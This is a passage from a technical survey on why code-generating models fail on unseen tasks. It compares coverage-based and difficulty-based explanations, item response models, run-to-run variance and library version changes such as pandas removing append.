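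A learner can fit this training data perfectly with an "add" step that flips the sign of every number it outputs and a "sort" step that flips the signs back before sorting. For the list [3, −1, 2], add-then-sort correctly gives [0, 3, 4]. But training never required "sum" to flip the signs back, so add-then-sum gives −7 instead of 7.

Including add-then-sum in training rules this out, because "sort" and "sum" then both have to read what "add" passes on. Double-then-sort can still fail, since different lists can have the same sum. "Double" could pass on the one-item list [8] instead of [6, −2, 4]. The sum is 8 either way, but sorting gives [8] instead of [−2, 4, 6]. To prevent this, training has to pair "double" with a step that reveals the whole list, such as "reverse". From add-then-sort, add-then-reverse and double-then-reverse, a learner can get double-then-sort right without seeing an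 example of it. This works as long as the learner lacks the capacity for a second convention that "reverse" can read and "sort" can't.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, use the term "connected support" for the requirement that training programs be linked. Two families of tasks are linked if they share a module, and support is connected if a chain of links joins every family to every other. The modules in this paper are sets of network weights that are added together, rather than steps in a sequence, but the same kind of failure occurs. With six modules used two at a time, training on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 includes every module. But the network may order its neurons differently for modules 1 to 3 than for modules 4 to 6, and then it fails on the pair 1–6. Adding the pair 3–4 to the training set fixes this.

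With both compositional and connected support, a network that fits the training tasks perfectly also solves every other combination, and the number of tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The theorem assumes that the learning network has the same form and size as the network that generated the tasks. In experiments with discrete tasks, making the learning network slightly larger helped, but one with more than eight times the hidden neurons or twice the modules recovered the true modules noticeably less well. The networks also did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task did.

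Which combinations training has to include depends on the function being learned. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) shows this by comparing two kinds of network. The first adds up one term φ(x_i) for each token and applies a simple function to the total. To learn φ, it needs every token value at every position, but not every combination. The second is a simplified version, with one attention layer, of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It adds up a term φ(x_i, x_j) for each pair of tokens, so it needs every pair of values at every pair of positions. Once it has learned those terms, a new combination or a longer sequence contains nothing unfamiliar.

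Both results assume unlimited training data, a target that the network can represent exactly, and a network of limited capacity. Without the last assumption, the learner could choose a function that equals the target f throughout the training region and f + c everywhere else. This function would have zero training error but be wrong on every new combination. Ahuja and Mansouri leave open whether ordinary training would find such a function.

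A learner can also be too limited to compose. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes work by Lippl and Stachenfeld on kernel models, which make predictions from a fixed representation of the input. These models can only add up values assigned to combinations of components that occurred in training. They cannot, for example, infer that a is equivalent to c from examples showing that a is equivalent to b and b to c.

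### From a few hundred tasks to millions

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, calculated how many tasks are enough when every intermediate result is visible. A task has T steps with D options for each, so there are D^T tasks. They prove that a learner can identify an unseen task with at most a 2% chance of failure after training on

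n = D ln(100DT)

tasks drawn at random. For the language with 30 primitives and six steps, this is 30 × ln(18,000), or about 294 tasks out of 729 million.

The logarithm comes from the need to draw every option at least once. A given option at a given step is missing from n random tasks with probability (1 − 1/D)^n, which is at most e^(−n/D). For the n above, this is at most 1/(100DT). There are DT step-option pairs, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most 1%. The remaining 1% allows for mistakes in identifying the new task from a few worked examples.

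The learner needs unlimited examples of each training task, and different options at a step must give detectably different results. Visible intermediate results matter most, because if the learner sees only final answers, the whole task is one step with D^T options, and the formula requires more training tasks than exist.

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this with small transformers on parity tasks. In each task, a model has to work out from examples which binary digits in a string matter and whether the number of ones among them is odd. With 15 digits, seven of which mattered, models trained on 122 tasks were over 95% accurate on about 6,400 unseen tasks. Those models wrote out the running result after each digit. Models that gave only the final answer did barely better than chance on an easier version, however many tasks they trained on.

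In another experiment, each task depended on three of ten digits, and the experimenters left particular kinds of task out of training. When they left out every task that used both digit 4 and digit 6, the model still scored 96.2% on those tasks. When they left out every task in which digit 5 came second among the three, it scored 45.6% on the omitted tasks, which is about chance. Training still contained 100 of the 120 tasks, many of which used digit 5 in first or third place. Each step needs only the running result and one new digit, so the model didn't need to see 4 and 6 together, but it had not learned to use digit 5 at the second step.

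Longer chains can also require more training tasks than the theorem predicts. When the task was to translate a word through a series of languages, the number required grew in proportion to the length of the chain, not its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this was because errors accumulated from step to step.

### Coverage without a list of primitives

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (first titled *The Coverage Principle*), define coverage from the training data alone. Their main task takes three tokens and returns one:

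t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The function f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate value, which f₂ combines with the third token. The learner receives only the three tokens and the final output.

Two input fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same output in every shared context. Suppose the training data contains (a, b, p) → 5 and (c, d, p) → 5. Then (a, b) and (c, d) are 1-equivalent, because they share one context, p, and lead to the same output in it. If the training data also contains (a, b, q) → 9, a learner can substitute (c, d) for (a, b) and predict 9 for (c, d, q), which is not in the training data.

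Chang and colleagues build a substitution graph to find every input that such swaps can reach. Each point is a possible input, and a line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of a training set is the set of inputs that a chain of lines connects to a training example. It depends only on the data, so anyone with the data can compute it before training a model.

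A larger k requires more evidence that two fragments are equivalent, which makes false matches less likely. Chang and colleagues used 50 tokens and filled the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, so two fragments have a 1/50 chance of sharing an intermediate value. If they don't share one, they still have a 1/50 chance of agreeing in a given context. The probability that the fragments are truly equivalent is therefore only about 50% after one agreement, but about 98% after two.

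They trained a network with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from scratch on 10,000 examples that used only 70% of the entries in each table. They then tested it on new combinations of those entries. The more shared contexts supported a test input, the sooner the model got it right, and inputs with little support still lagged after long training. Accuracy on inputs that required an entry missing from training stayed at chance, 1 in 50, throughout. Coverage with k = 1 wasn't enough in practice. A training set of 5,000 examples already covered every test input built from familiar entries at k = 1, but the model needed about 20,000 to get them all right.

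They also prove that, with n tokens, full coverage requires the number of examples N to grow roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k). A rough count gives the same exponent. Let p = N/n³ be the share of all possible inputs that appear in training. Two fragments both occur with a given third token with probability p², so they share k contexts with probability of about (np²)^k. About n fragments lead to each intermediate value, and each fragment needs at least one equivalent partner among them, so n(np²)^k must be at least about 1. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

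The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data required by about 4.8. It hardly changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For a chain of three functions, the exponent was 2.58, but it fell to 1.76 when the model learned to write out the intermediate values.

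Reusing a variable makes the task harder to learn. If x₂ feeds into both f₁ and f₂, two fragments with the same intermediate value behave alike only if they also have the same x₂, so the evidence for their equivalence is split among the values of x₂. Under the usual training schedule, models failed to master this task even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations in training, and writing out intermediate values helped only partly. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it still represented the intermediate value separately for each x₂. Programs often reuse variables. For example, a program that keeps only the numbers above a list's average uses the list once to compute the average and again to filter it. If code models learn in the same way, they should need more training data to learn such programs than to learn equally long chains that use each value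 once.

The theory makes no prediction for inputs outside coverage. A learner that only swaps equivalent fragments has no basis for predicting the outputs there, but other learners may have one. The models in these experiments scored at chance because random tables contain no other regularities. Chang and colleagues describe two regularities that real tasks do have. Functions have general properties, so a learner that knows addition is commutative can infer 7 + 3 from 3 + 7. The same operation also recurs in different places, so a learner with a single representation of "sort" could use it at a step where it never appeared in training. The parity model's failure with digit 5 shows that models don't always do this.

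*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* describes another limit on applying these results to programs. Chang and colleagues test new inputs to one fixed function, whereas a new sequence of primitives is usually a new function. For a code generator, the closest equivalent would be prompt fragments. "Drop the negatives" and "remove the numbers below zero" call for the same code in many contexts, so a model could swap one for the other in a new request.

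### Whether scale is enough

Adding parameters didn't reduce the data that Chang and colleagues' models needed. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got a more hopeful result with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks with no built-in division into parts. Each task was built by adding together up to K of M modules, which were again sets of weights. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks began to solve held-out tasks, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough data, larger networks did better. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² on held-out combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of specifying the task, including by examples alone.

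A larger network also has more room to memorize its training tasks, and Ahuja and Mansouri's counterexample shows that zero training error doesn't rule this out. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks to within error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, whereas memorizing every task separately would take exponentially many. They suggest that training favours the simpler solution, but it is still unknown when training is guaranteed to find it.

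Coverage still mattered at scale. Performance dropped when a module was missing from training or when support was disconnected. It also dropped noticeably when a few modules were especially rare, but not when a few were especially common. The paper's first title was *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the revised wording, "can lead", fits these results better. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and diversity of training data for vision models and found that diversity, not amount alone, drives compositional generalization.

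These findings are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues. In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, a module contributes to the weights in the same way wherever it occurs, so each task gives information about many others. A model has to learn a random table entry by entry, and extra parameters can't supply a missing entry. Most code is probably closer to Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, since a library function does the same thing in every program that calls it.

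### Where the first two views disagree

Importance weighting can't distinguish between compositions missing from training, because they all have an infinite density ratio. The second view can predict different outcomes for them. If success in the six-step language depends on pairs, a new program should succeed when all five of its pairs are common in training and fail when one of them never occurs there.

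The parity experiment tests this disagreement on a small scale. The model solved nearly all of one group of omitted tasks and did no better than chance on the other. The density of whole tasks can't explain the difference, because it was zero in training for both groups, but coverage of each digit at each step can. The result also counts against a cruder version of the second view, in which each primitive only has to appear somewhere in training.

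Defenders of both views expect a few well-chosen examples to help more than many familiar ones. Defenders of the first view would add programs similar to the one that fails, while defenders of the second would add any program that contains the missing combination, even if the rest of it is unrelated.

A defender of the first view could measure density over pairs instead of whole programs. A new program made of common pairs would then lie within the support of training, and the two views would often make the same predictions. This change is reasonable, but density theory gives no reason to count pairs rather than single primitives or runs of four. Showing that a model that handles every pair will also handle the whole program requires further assumptions about the target and the learner, such as those of Schug and colleagues. The second view must also account for density, as the first does,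 because rare modules and weakly supported fragments caused errors even when training included them.

### What counts as a primitive?

The theorems assume that tasks divide into a fixed set of parts, but real programs have no agreed list of primitives. To most programmers "sort" is a single call, but someone who writes a sorting routine builds it out of loops, comparisons and swaps. Training covers almost every pair of primitives if they are single characters, but almost none if they are whole functions. Anyone who chooses the size after seeing the results can describe every success as covered and every failure as uncovered. Redhardt and colleagues accept part of this objection. They used synthetic tasks because the process behind real data is mostly unknown, and they leave open which real training distributions support composition.

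One reply is to take the pieces from a program's syntax. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) represents a program as a graph and looks at connected structures of two to four nodes, such as a parent and its child or two neighbouring siblings. In sorted(filter(…)), the outer call and the inner one form such a structure. A grandparent and grandchild without the node between them don't. The paper's conjecture is that a test program is hard if it contains a local structure that never occurs in training. Because the pieces are defined before anyone runs the model, results can refute this conjecture.

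Because of composition equivalence, a program with an unfamiliar structure may compute a familiar function. Syntax is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a program is unseen, and *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* argues that a program should count as unseen only if it computes a new function.

Chang and colleagues' definition avoids the objection more directly, because it identifies interchangeable fragments by their effects and needs no list of primitives. At present it applies only to fixed-length inputs with single-token outputs. It also requires different fragments to occur in exactly the same context, which rarely happens in long prompts.

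The pieces are easier to agree on in semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into a formal language such as database queries, because the formal language has a fixed grammar. Even there, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *MC2*, found that large language models, including advanced ones, did not reliably generalize when given only as many worked examples as compositional generalization requires in theory. A defender of the second view can answer that a single occurrence is weak evidence, as it was for Chang and colleagues' models. But then a forecast needs to consider whether each piece appears in training, how often, and in how many contexts.

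## Third view: failure follows task difficulty

On the third view, the number of steps in a task affects how often a model fails, however close the task is to the training data. A long program can consist entirely of familiar operations joined in familiar ways. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake. It finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 300-step task 5% of the time. If more training data on similar tasks raised its reliability to 99.5% per step, it would still fail the 300-step task nearly 80% of the time. Real models test and repair their work, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

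Tasks also differ in how much state a model has to keep track of, meaning values that change while the program runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, describe a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution and keeps the original value elsewhere. Saving the figure stores the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time someone saves and reloads it. The fix takes three lines, but none of the 19 coding agents in the study found it. (An agent is a model with a scaffold, software that lets it read files, run commands and try again.)

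A task can also be hard because its description leaves something out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A correct program that uses another name fails, and practice on similar tasks wouldn't reveal the name.

### Item response models

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from a table of right and wrong answers. For code, the students are models and the questions are tasks:

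P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the probability of success is 0.5. With a = 1 and θ = 1, a model solves a task of difficulty 0 with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and a task of difficulty 3 with probability σ(−2), or 0.12. If a is 2 instead, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.02.

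Only the difference between θ and b matters, so researchers fix the scale by, for example, setting the average ability to zero. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination. The order of task difficulty is then the same for all code-generating models, and a better model is more likely to solve each task.

The formula does not include the training distribution. This conflicts with the first two views, under which a task is hard for a model if its training lacked something the task needs. If those views are right, models trained on different data should fail on different tasks.

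Fitted difficulty seems to measure something like the amount of work a task takes. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty, b, from models' results alone and compared it with the time skilled people need, using 170 tasks with known times. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much time.

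### Forecasting results on unseen tasks

A task's difficulty, b, can't be fitted if no model has tried the task, so Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted it from the task itself. They fitted a Rasch model to published results on four benchmarks for coding agents, then trained a linear model to predict each task's difficulty from two kinds of features. One was an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the task and its reference solution. The other was a set of 15 ratings by language models of qualities such as how much reasoning the task requires and how much of the codebase it involves.

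The forecasts were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline used only each agent or model's overall success rate. The upper limit came from an item response model fitted to all the results, including the ones being predicted.

| What was new | Baseline | With task features | Upper limit |
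|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks in SWE-bench Pro (harder fixes) | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks in GSO (making code faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| The whole of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| The whole of GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

Task difficulty is partly predictable before any agent attempts the task, but much less so on a new benchmark. Some of the predictive accuracy depends on information that a user wouldn't have. The AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786 with ratings of the problem statement alone, and 0.845 when the ratings also covered the repository, the tests and the reference solution.

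AUC can overstate how well such forecasts predict task difficulty, because a forecast can also raise its AUC by identifying which agents are good. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, showed this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, where giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715. They preferred to measure how well predicted difficulty ranks the tasks within a benchmark. Their best predictor that didn't use reference solutions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with fitted difficulty when training included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks absent from training.

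### Tasks that every model fails

If long or intricate solutions cause failure, the tasks that every model fails should tend to have such solutions. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, one attempt each at 865 tasks from four benchmarks. All six failed 114 of them: one of 164 in HumanEval, two of 378 in MBPP (short Python exercises), 35 of 175 in LiveCodeBench (programming contests) and 76 of 148 in the hard part of BigCodeBench (tasks that use many libraries). One failed attempt per model is weak evidence that the models always fail a task. If each model had a 20% chance of solving it, all six would still fail about 26% of the time.

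The researchers measured the static complexity of each reference solution, including its length, branching, nesting and number of function calls. In LiveCodeBench, models failed more often on tasks with more complex reference solutions, and a single complexity measure explained up to 32% of the variation. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship in the other three benchmarks.

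They then read the failed programs and found four recurring weaknesses, often several in one task. The most common was a flawed or incomplete algorithm, which appeared in 67 tasks. In 45 tasks, programs solved a different problem from the one given, and in 42 their output had the wrong format. In 29, programs mishandled unusual cases, such as files inside subfolders.

The problems that models mistook for other problems are also hard for the first view to explain. One HumanEval task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with at least one nested pair. All six models treated it as the standard exercise of checking whether brackets balance. They failed because the task resembles very common ones, and they solved those instead.

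Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same mismatch between complexity and failure in larger codebases. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real bug reports, 55 were not solved by any of the 19 agents. Twelve of the 55 needed changes to at most ten lines of one file, and human annotators had judged that each would take under an hour. These fixes were not significantly longer than the fixes for 25 equally simple tasks that every agent solved. The best agent found the right file on all twelve. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures to gaps in architectural reasoning and domain knowledge, but the gaps in domain knowledge could simply mean missing training data.

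Many of the tasks that models fail are also defective. Sharifloo and colleagues found vague prompts paired with strict tests, especially in BigCodeBench. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest failures on that benchmark, although it was the weakest model on HumanEval and MBPP. Claude failed one task they describe because it followed normal networking practice and skipped two reserved addresses, while Llama took the prompt literally and passed. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

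OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. The best pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Any list of tasks that models fail will therefore include some broken tasks and quickly go out of date.

### A hard task, a weak model or a bad run

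An agent can also fail a task that it usually solves. In one set of results, an agent solved one Django task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, use these two tasks to show how a predictor can look better than it is. A predictor that gives every run the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9, correctly ranks 81 of the 100 possible pairs of a success and a failure, and ranks one wrongly. The other 18 are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 0.90. But within either task all ten runs have the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

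The same pattern appeared in a larger set of about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models. Scoring each run by how often that model's other runs failed the same task gave an AUC of 0.945 overall but 0.5, which is chance, within tasks. Predictors based on the run so far reached only 0.52 within tasks after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, they stayed at about 0.5. Internal signals from two other models did little better early in a run, though Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could not rule out a weak effect.

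*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) also separated out the effect of the model's ability. Seven models each attempted the SWE-bench Verified tasks once. A score based only on how many of 16 other models failed a task predicted failure with an AUC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the run itself. Once difficulty and the model's identity were known, information from the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

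Researchers cannot tell bad luck from a poor match between model and task when each task is attempted only once, so Shi and Assunção also used data in which two Llama models had each attempted 522 tasks at least four times. Task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes and run-to-run variation for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited than the other to particular tasks.

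That last figure slightly favours the third view, since the first two imply that models with different training data will have different weak spots. The evidence is weak because the two models come from one family and probably share most of their training data. A comparison of 23 more varied models provides stronger evidence. Weaker models sometimes solved tasks that stronger ones failed, but no more often than in simulations where the models ranked in the same order on every task. Shi and Assunção caution that they have not measured how much specialization this test could detect.

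### What no theory can name

Run-to-run variation limits how well all three views can predict failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per task for each set-up. An agent built on DeepSWE-Preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would pass some attempts and fail others on 37.4% of tasks. For a stronger agent, the figure was 27.1%. The variation persisted when the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next token, because the hardware and software that run them introduce small differences. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of GLM-5.1 under identical conditions gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test points.

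A theory that works from the prompt and the training data, like a distance or confidence signal computed before the run, makes the same forecast for every run of a task. In Shi and Assunção's repeated runs, no such forecast could explain more than about 58% of the variation. Even someone who knew a task's exact chance of passing would make errors. If the chance is 0.17, the best guess for a single attempt is failure, which is wrong 17% of the time.

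A theory can therefore predict whether the model will fail on a task only when the model's chance of passing is near 0 or 1. For other tasks, it can at best predict that chance. Tests of the three views should compare pass rates over many attempts. Otherwise, an unlucky run will look like a gap in the training data.

### Is difficulty only rarity?

The main objection to the third view is that item response models measure how hard a task is without explaining why. Most code models learn from much the same public code, so a task that needs rare code may be hard for all of them and have a high fitted b even if it takes only a few steps. Krsteski and Meyer accept that fitted difficulty may include the effect of familiarity. Two of the ratings that Ge and colleagues used cover how unusual the task is and whether it is a common type of bug, so some of their forecasting success may come from rarity.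 Human completion time doesn't separate difficulty from rarity either, because longer programs are usually rarer too.

There is also direct evidence that exposure makes tasks easier. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the library's release notes. The task had the same number of steps for a model that had never seen those notes, but it was much harder.

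Defenders of the third view can reply that the same task can be posed in familiar and unfamiliar forms, for instance in Python and in a rare language. The algorithm and the tests stay the same, but there is less relevant training data for the rare language. Suppose difficulty is t + c, where t depends on the task and c on the form. If only the task matters, c is zero and pass rates don't change. If only rarity matters, tasks posed in equally rare forms should be equally hard, however many steps they take. If both matter, pass rates should fall in the rarer form, but the order of the tasks should stay roughly the same. With a = 1, θ = 1 and c = 2, the pass rate would drop from 0.73 to 0.27 for a task with t = 0, and from 0.12 to 0.02 for a task with t = 3.

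Two factors complicate the comparison. A rare language may lack a library function that Python has, which adds steps to the task, so a fall in pass rates could overstate the effect of scarce training data. An algorithm that is common in Python also remains familiar when the model has to write it in another language, so if pass rates don't fall, the model may have transferred what it learned from Python.

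## Do code failures fit the three kinds of shift?

Each of the three kinds of shift changes one distribution and holds another fixed. Likewise, posing the same task in Python and in a rare language is informative only if the experimenter can say what changed and what stayed the same. Statisticians developed these categories mostly for problems in which an input has one right answer from a short list. A coding prompt has an endless number of right answers, and which ones are right can depend on the version of a library. Covariate shift and concept shift still apply to code with small changes to their definitions, but label shift needs much coarser labels. A fourth kind of shift arises only once the model starts generating code.

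### Many correct programs for one prompt

When a prompt has many correct programs, P(y|x) records what programmers tend to write. Whether a program is correct is a separate matter. Let c(x, y) be 1 if program y is correct for prompt x and 0 if it isn't, and let f(y|x) be the probability that the model writes y. The risk in use is then

R_Q(f) = Σ_x q(x) Σ_y f(y|x) (1 − c(x, y))

Q(y|x), the distribution of programs that people write once the model is in use, does not appear in this formula. Suppose 70% of the programmers behind the training data added up squares with a loop, while everyone at a new firm uses a one-line expression. P(y|x) and Q(y|x) differ, so this is concept shift by the usual definition, but a model that writes loops still passes every test. If instead a library removes a function and programmers keep calling it for a month, P(y|x) equals Q(y|x) during that month, so there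 is no concept shift, but programs that call the function now fail.

A model can fail even without any shift. If 10% of the programs in the training data contain a bug, a model that reproduces P(y|x) perfectly fails 10% of the time on the distribution it learned from.

Defenders of the taxonomy can answer that its main theorem, on importance weighting, requires only that the model's chance of failing on a given input be the same in training and in use, not that P(y|x) stay fixed. For a finished model, this condition holds whenever c stays fixed. They can therefore define covariate shift for code as a change in how often each prompt occurs while c stays fixed. Under this definition, a developer who tests a model by running its programs can ignore changes in style.

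Style matters more during training, because the model learns from programs that people wrote and is never given c. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates assumptions about how demonstrators write from assumptions about what counts as correct. One definition of correctness is compatible with many writing habits. If three prompts have ten correct programs each, and a demonstrator picks uniformly at random from some nonempty subset of them for each prompt, there are 1,023³ possible habits, or about 1.07 billion. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, makes the demonstrators' programs as probable as possible, so it fits their habits. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to generalize even when there are few candidate definitions of correctness. A different method succeeds with a number of demonstrations that grows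 only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

Seeing one correct program also doesn't show which other programs are correct. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. In all but one of the possible worlds, answer 1 is right for every input, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the input. In the remaining world, 2 and 3 are right for every input and 1 is always wrong. A learner with a checker can propose answer 1 once. If the checker accepts it, the learner always answers 1, and otherwise it always answers 2. But a learner that sees only demonstrations, from someone who never uses answer 1, cannot tell which world it is in, however many demonstrations it gets.

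Even when demonstrations are enough, the number needed for an error of ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ if each input has at most ℓ correct answers, in cases where the number of checks needed grows only as 1/ε. With three correct answers, cutting the error to a tenth could take 1,000 times as many demonstrations but only ten times as many checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. For code, fine-tuning on people's programs corresponds to learning from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning with tests corresponds to learning from a checker. The theorems need a fixed ℓ, but the number of correct programs for a task has no limit, since anyone can add a comment or rename a variable. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no dimension of the usual kind (one determined by finite parts of the class) can characterize which classes are learnable.

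The number of attempts matters in this theory too. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers demonstrators who are sometimes wrong. When only the best of k answers counts, as in pass@k, allowing two answers instead of one reduces the number of demonstrations required in the worst case from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε, where ε is the error. For an error of 1%, this reduces the number from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants.

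### When a library changes

The Python library pandas, which handles tables of data, used to have a method for adding the rows of one table to another, so df1.append(df2) was a correct answer to the request "add the rows of df2 to df1". The pandas 1.5 documentation marks the method as deprecated since version 1.4, meaning it still worked but users should stop relying on it. *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* lists it as removed and recommends the function concat instead. For anyone who upgraded to 2.0.0, c(x, y) for the append program fell from 1 to 0 although the request had not changed, so this was concept shift.

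The harm from pandas removing append depended on which correct program a model preferred. In *Px pandas2* (2023), a fix to the plotting library Plotly, the contributor alexcjohnson replaced append with concat and noted that concat had existed since at least version 0.13. Plotly's tests produced identical pages with pandas 1.1.5 and 2.0.1. The removal would have caused no failures for a model that always wrote concat, but a model that always wrote append would have gone from always succeeding to always failing.

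Version 2.0 also changed some results without causing an error. Before version 2.0, the function to_datetime guessed the format of each date separately, so given 13-01-2000 and 12-01-2000, it read the second as 1 December. It now applies the first date's format to both and reads the second as 12 January.

Putting the version in the prompt turns this concept shift into covariate shift. Let v be the installed version. If the prompt leaves it out, the chance that program y works is

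Σ_v P(v|x) c(x, v, y)

A program that runs under pandas 1.5 will always run under pandas 1.5, so c(x, v, y) never changes, and only the mix of versions, P(v|x), does. Suppose 90% of the training requests came from users of older versions, and 90% of the requests in use come from users of version 2.0 or later. The append program's chance of working then drops from 0.9 to 0.1. But if the prompt includes the version, the input is the pair (x, v). The correct programs for each pair are fixed, and only the frequencies of the pairs change. Requests for the new version have a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and those for older versions a weight of about 0.11, so 10,000 training examples are equivalent to about 1,230 examples from use. Requests for a version released after training have an infinite weight because their frequency in training was zero.

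This trick seems to work for any concept shift, since one can always add whatever changed to the input. Whether something counts as concept shift therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the world. This is useful for code because many projects list their library versions in a file, which a tool can copy into the prompt.

It is less clear whether this helps in practice. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) contains 328 problems about changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt names a library version, and hidden tests run the model's program with that version installed. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, early enough for most of the models to have seen them in training. The leading models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still solved only 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt. Success rates were mostly 55% to 65% where a function's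 behaviour had changed, but 25% to 50% where the task needed a newly added feature, which training data would have covered less. Retrieving relevant documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%.

These scores don't show how much the version number contributed, because every prompt had one. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a version number, testing 13 models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy without tools or extended reasoning. In one task, models filled in a missing call in real code. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number as well did not measurably improve accuracy for any model family.

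This result is weaker than it looks, because more than four in five of the functions in that task had never changed, so a version number could not have helped with them. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a stricter selection that discards any task whose generated solution passes under both the old and new versions, as a solution using concat would. But across all of LibEvoBench's tasks, even the best models did worse on functions that had changed. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on changed ones, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. In a separate test on PyTorch, extended reasoning raised scores, but the gap still widened from older releases to newer ones.

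Cipollone and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that mixes code from many versions. If most training files don't state their version, a model can learn only the mixture over v in the formula above, not which program goes with which version. Naming the version in the prompt makes the shift a covariate shift in theory, but v is missing from the input in nearly all the training data. Adding documentation works better because it gives the model the facts that the version number only refers to.

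### Programs as labels

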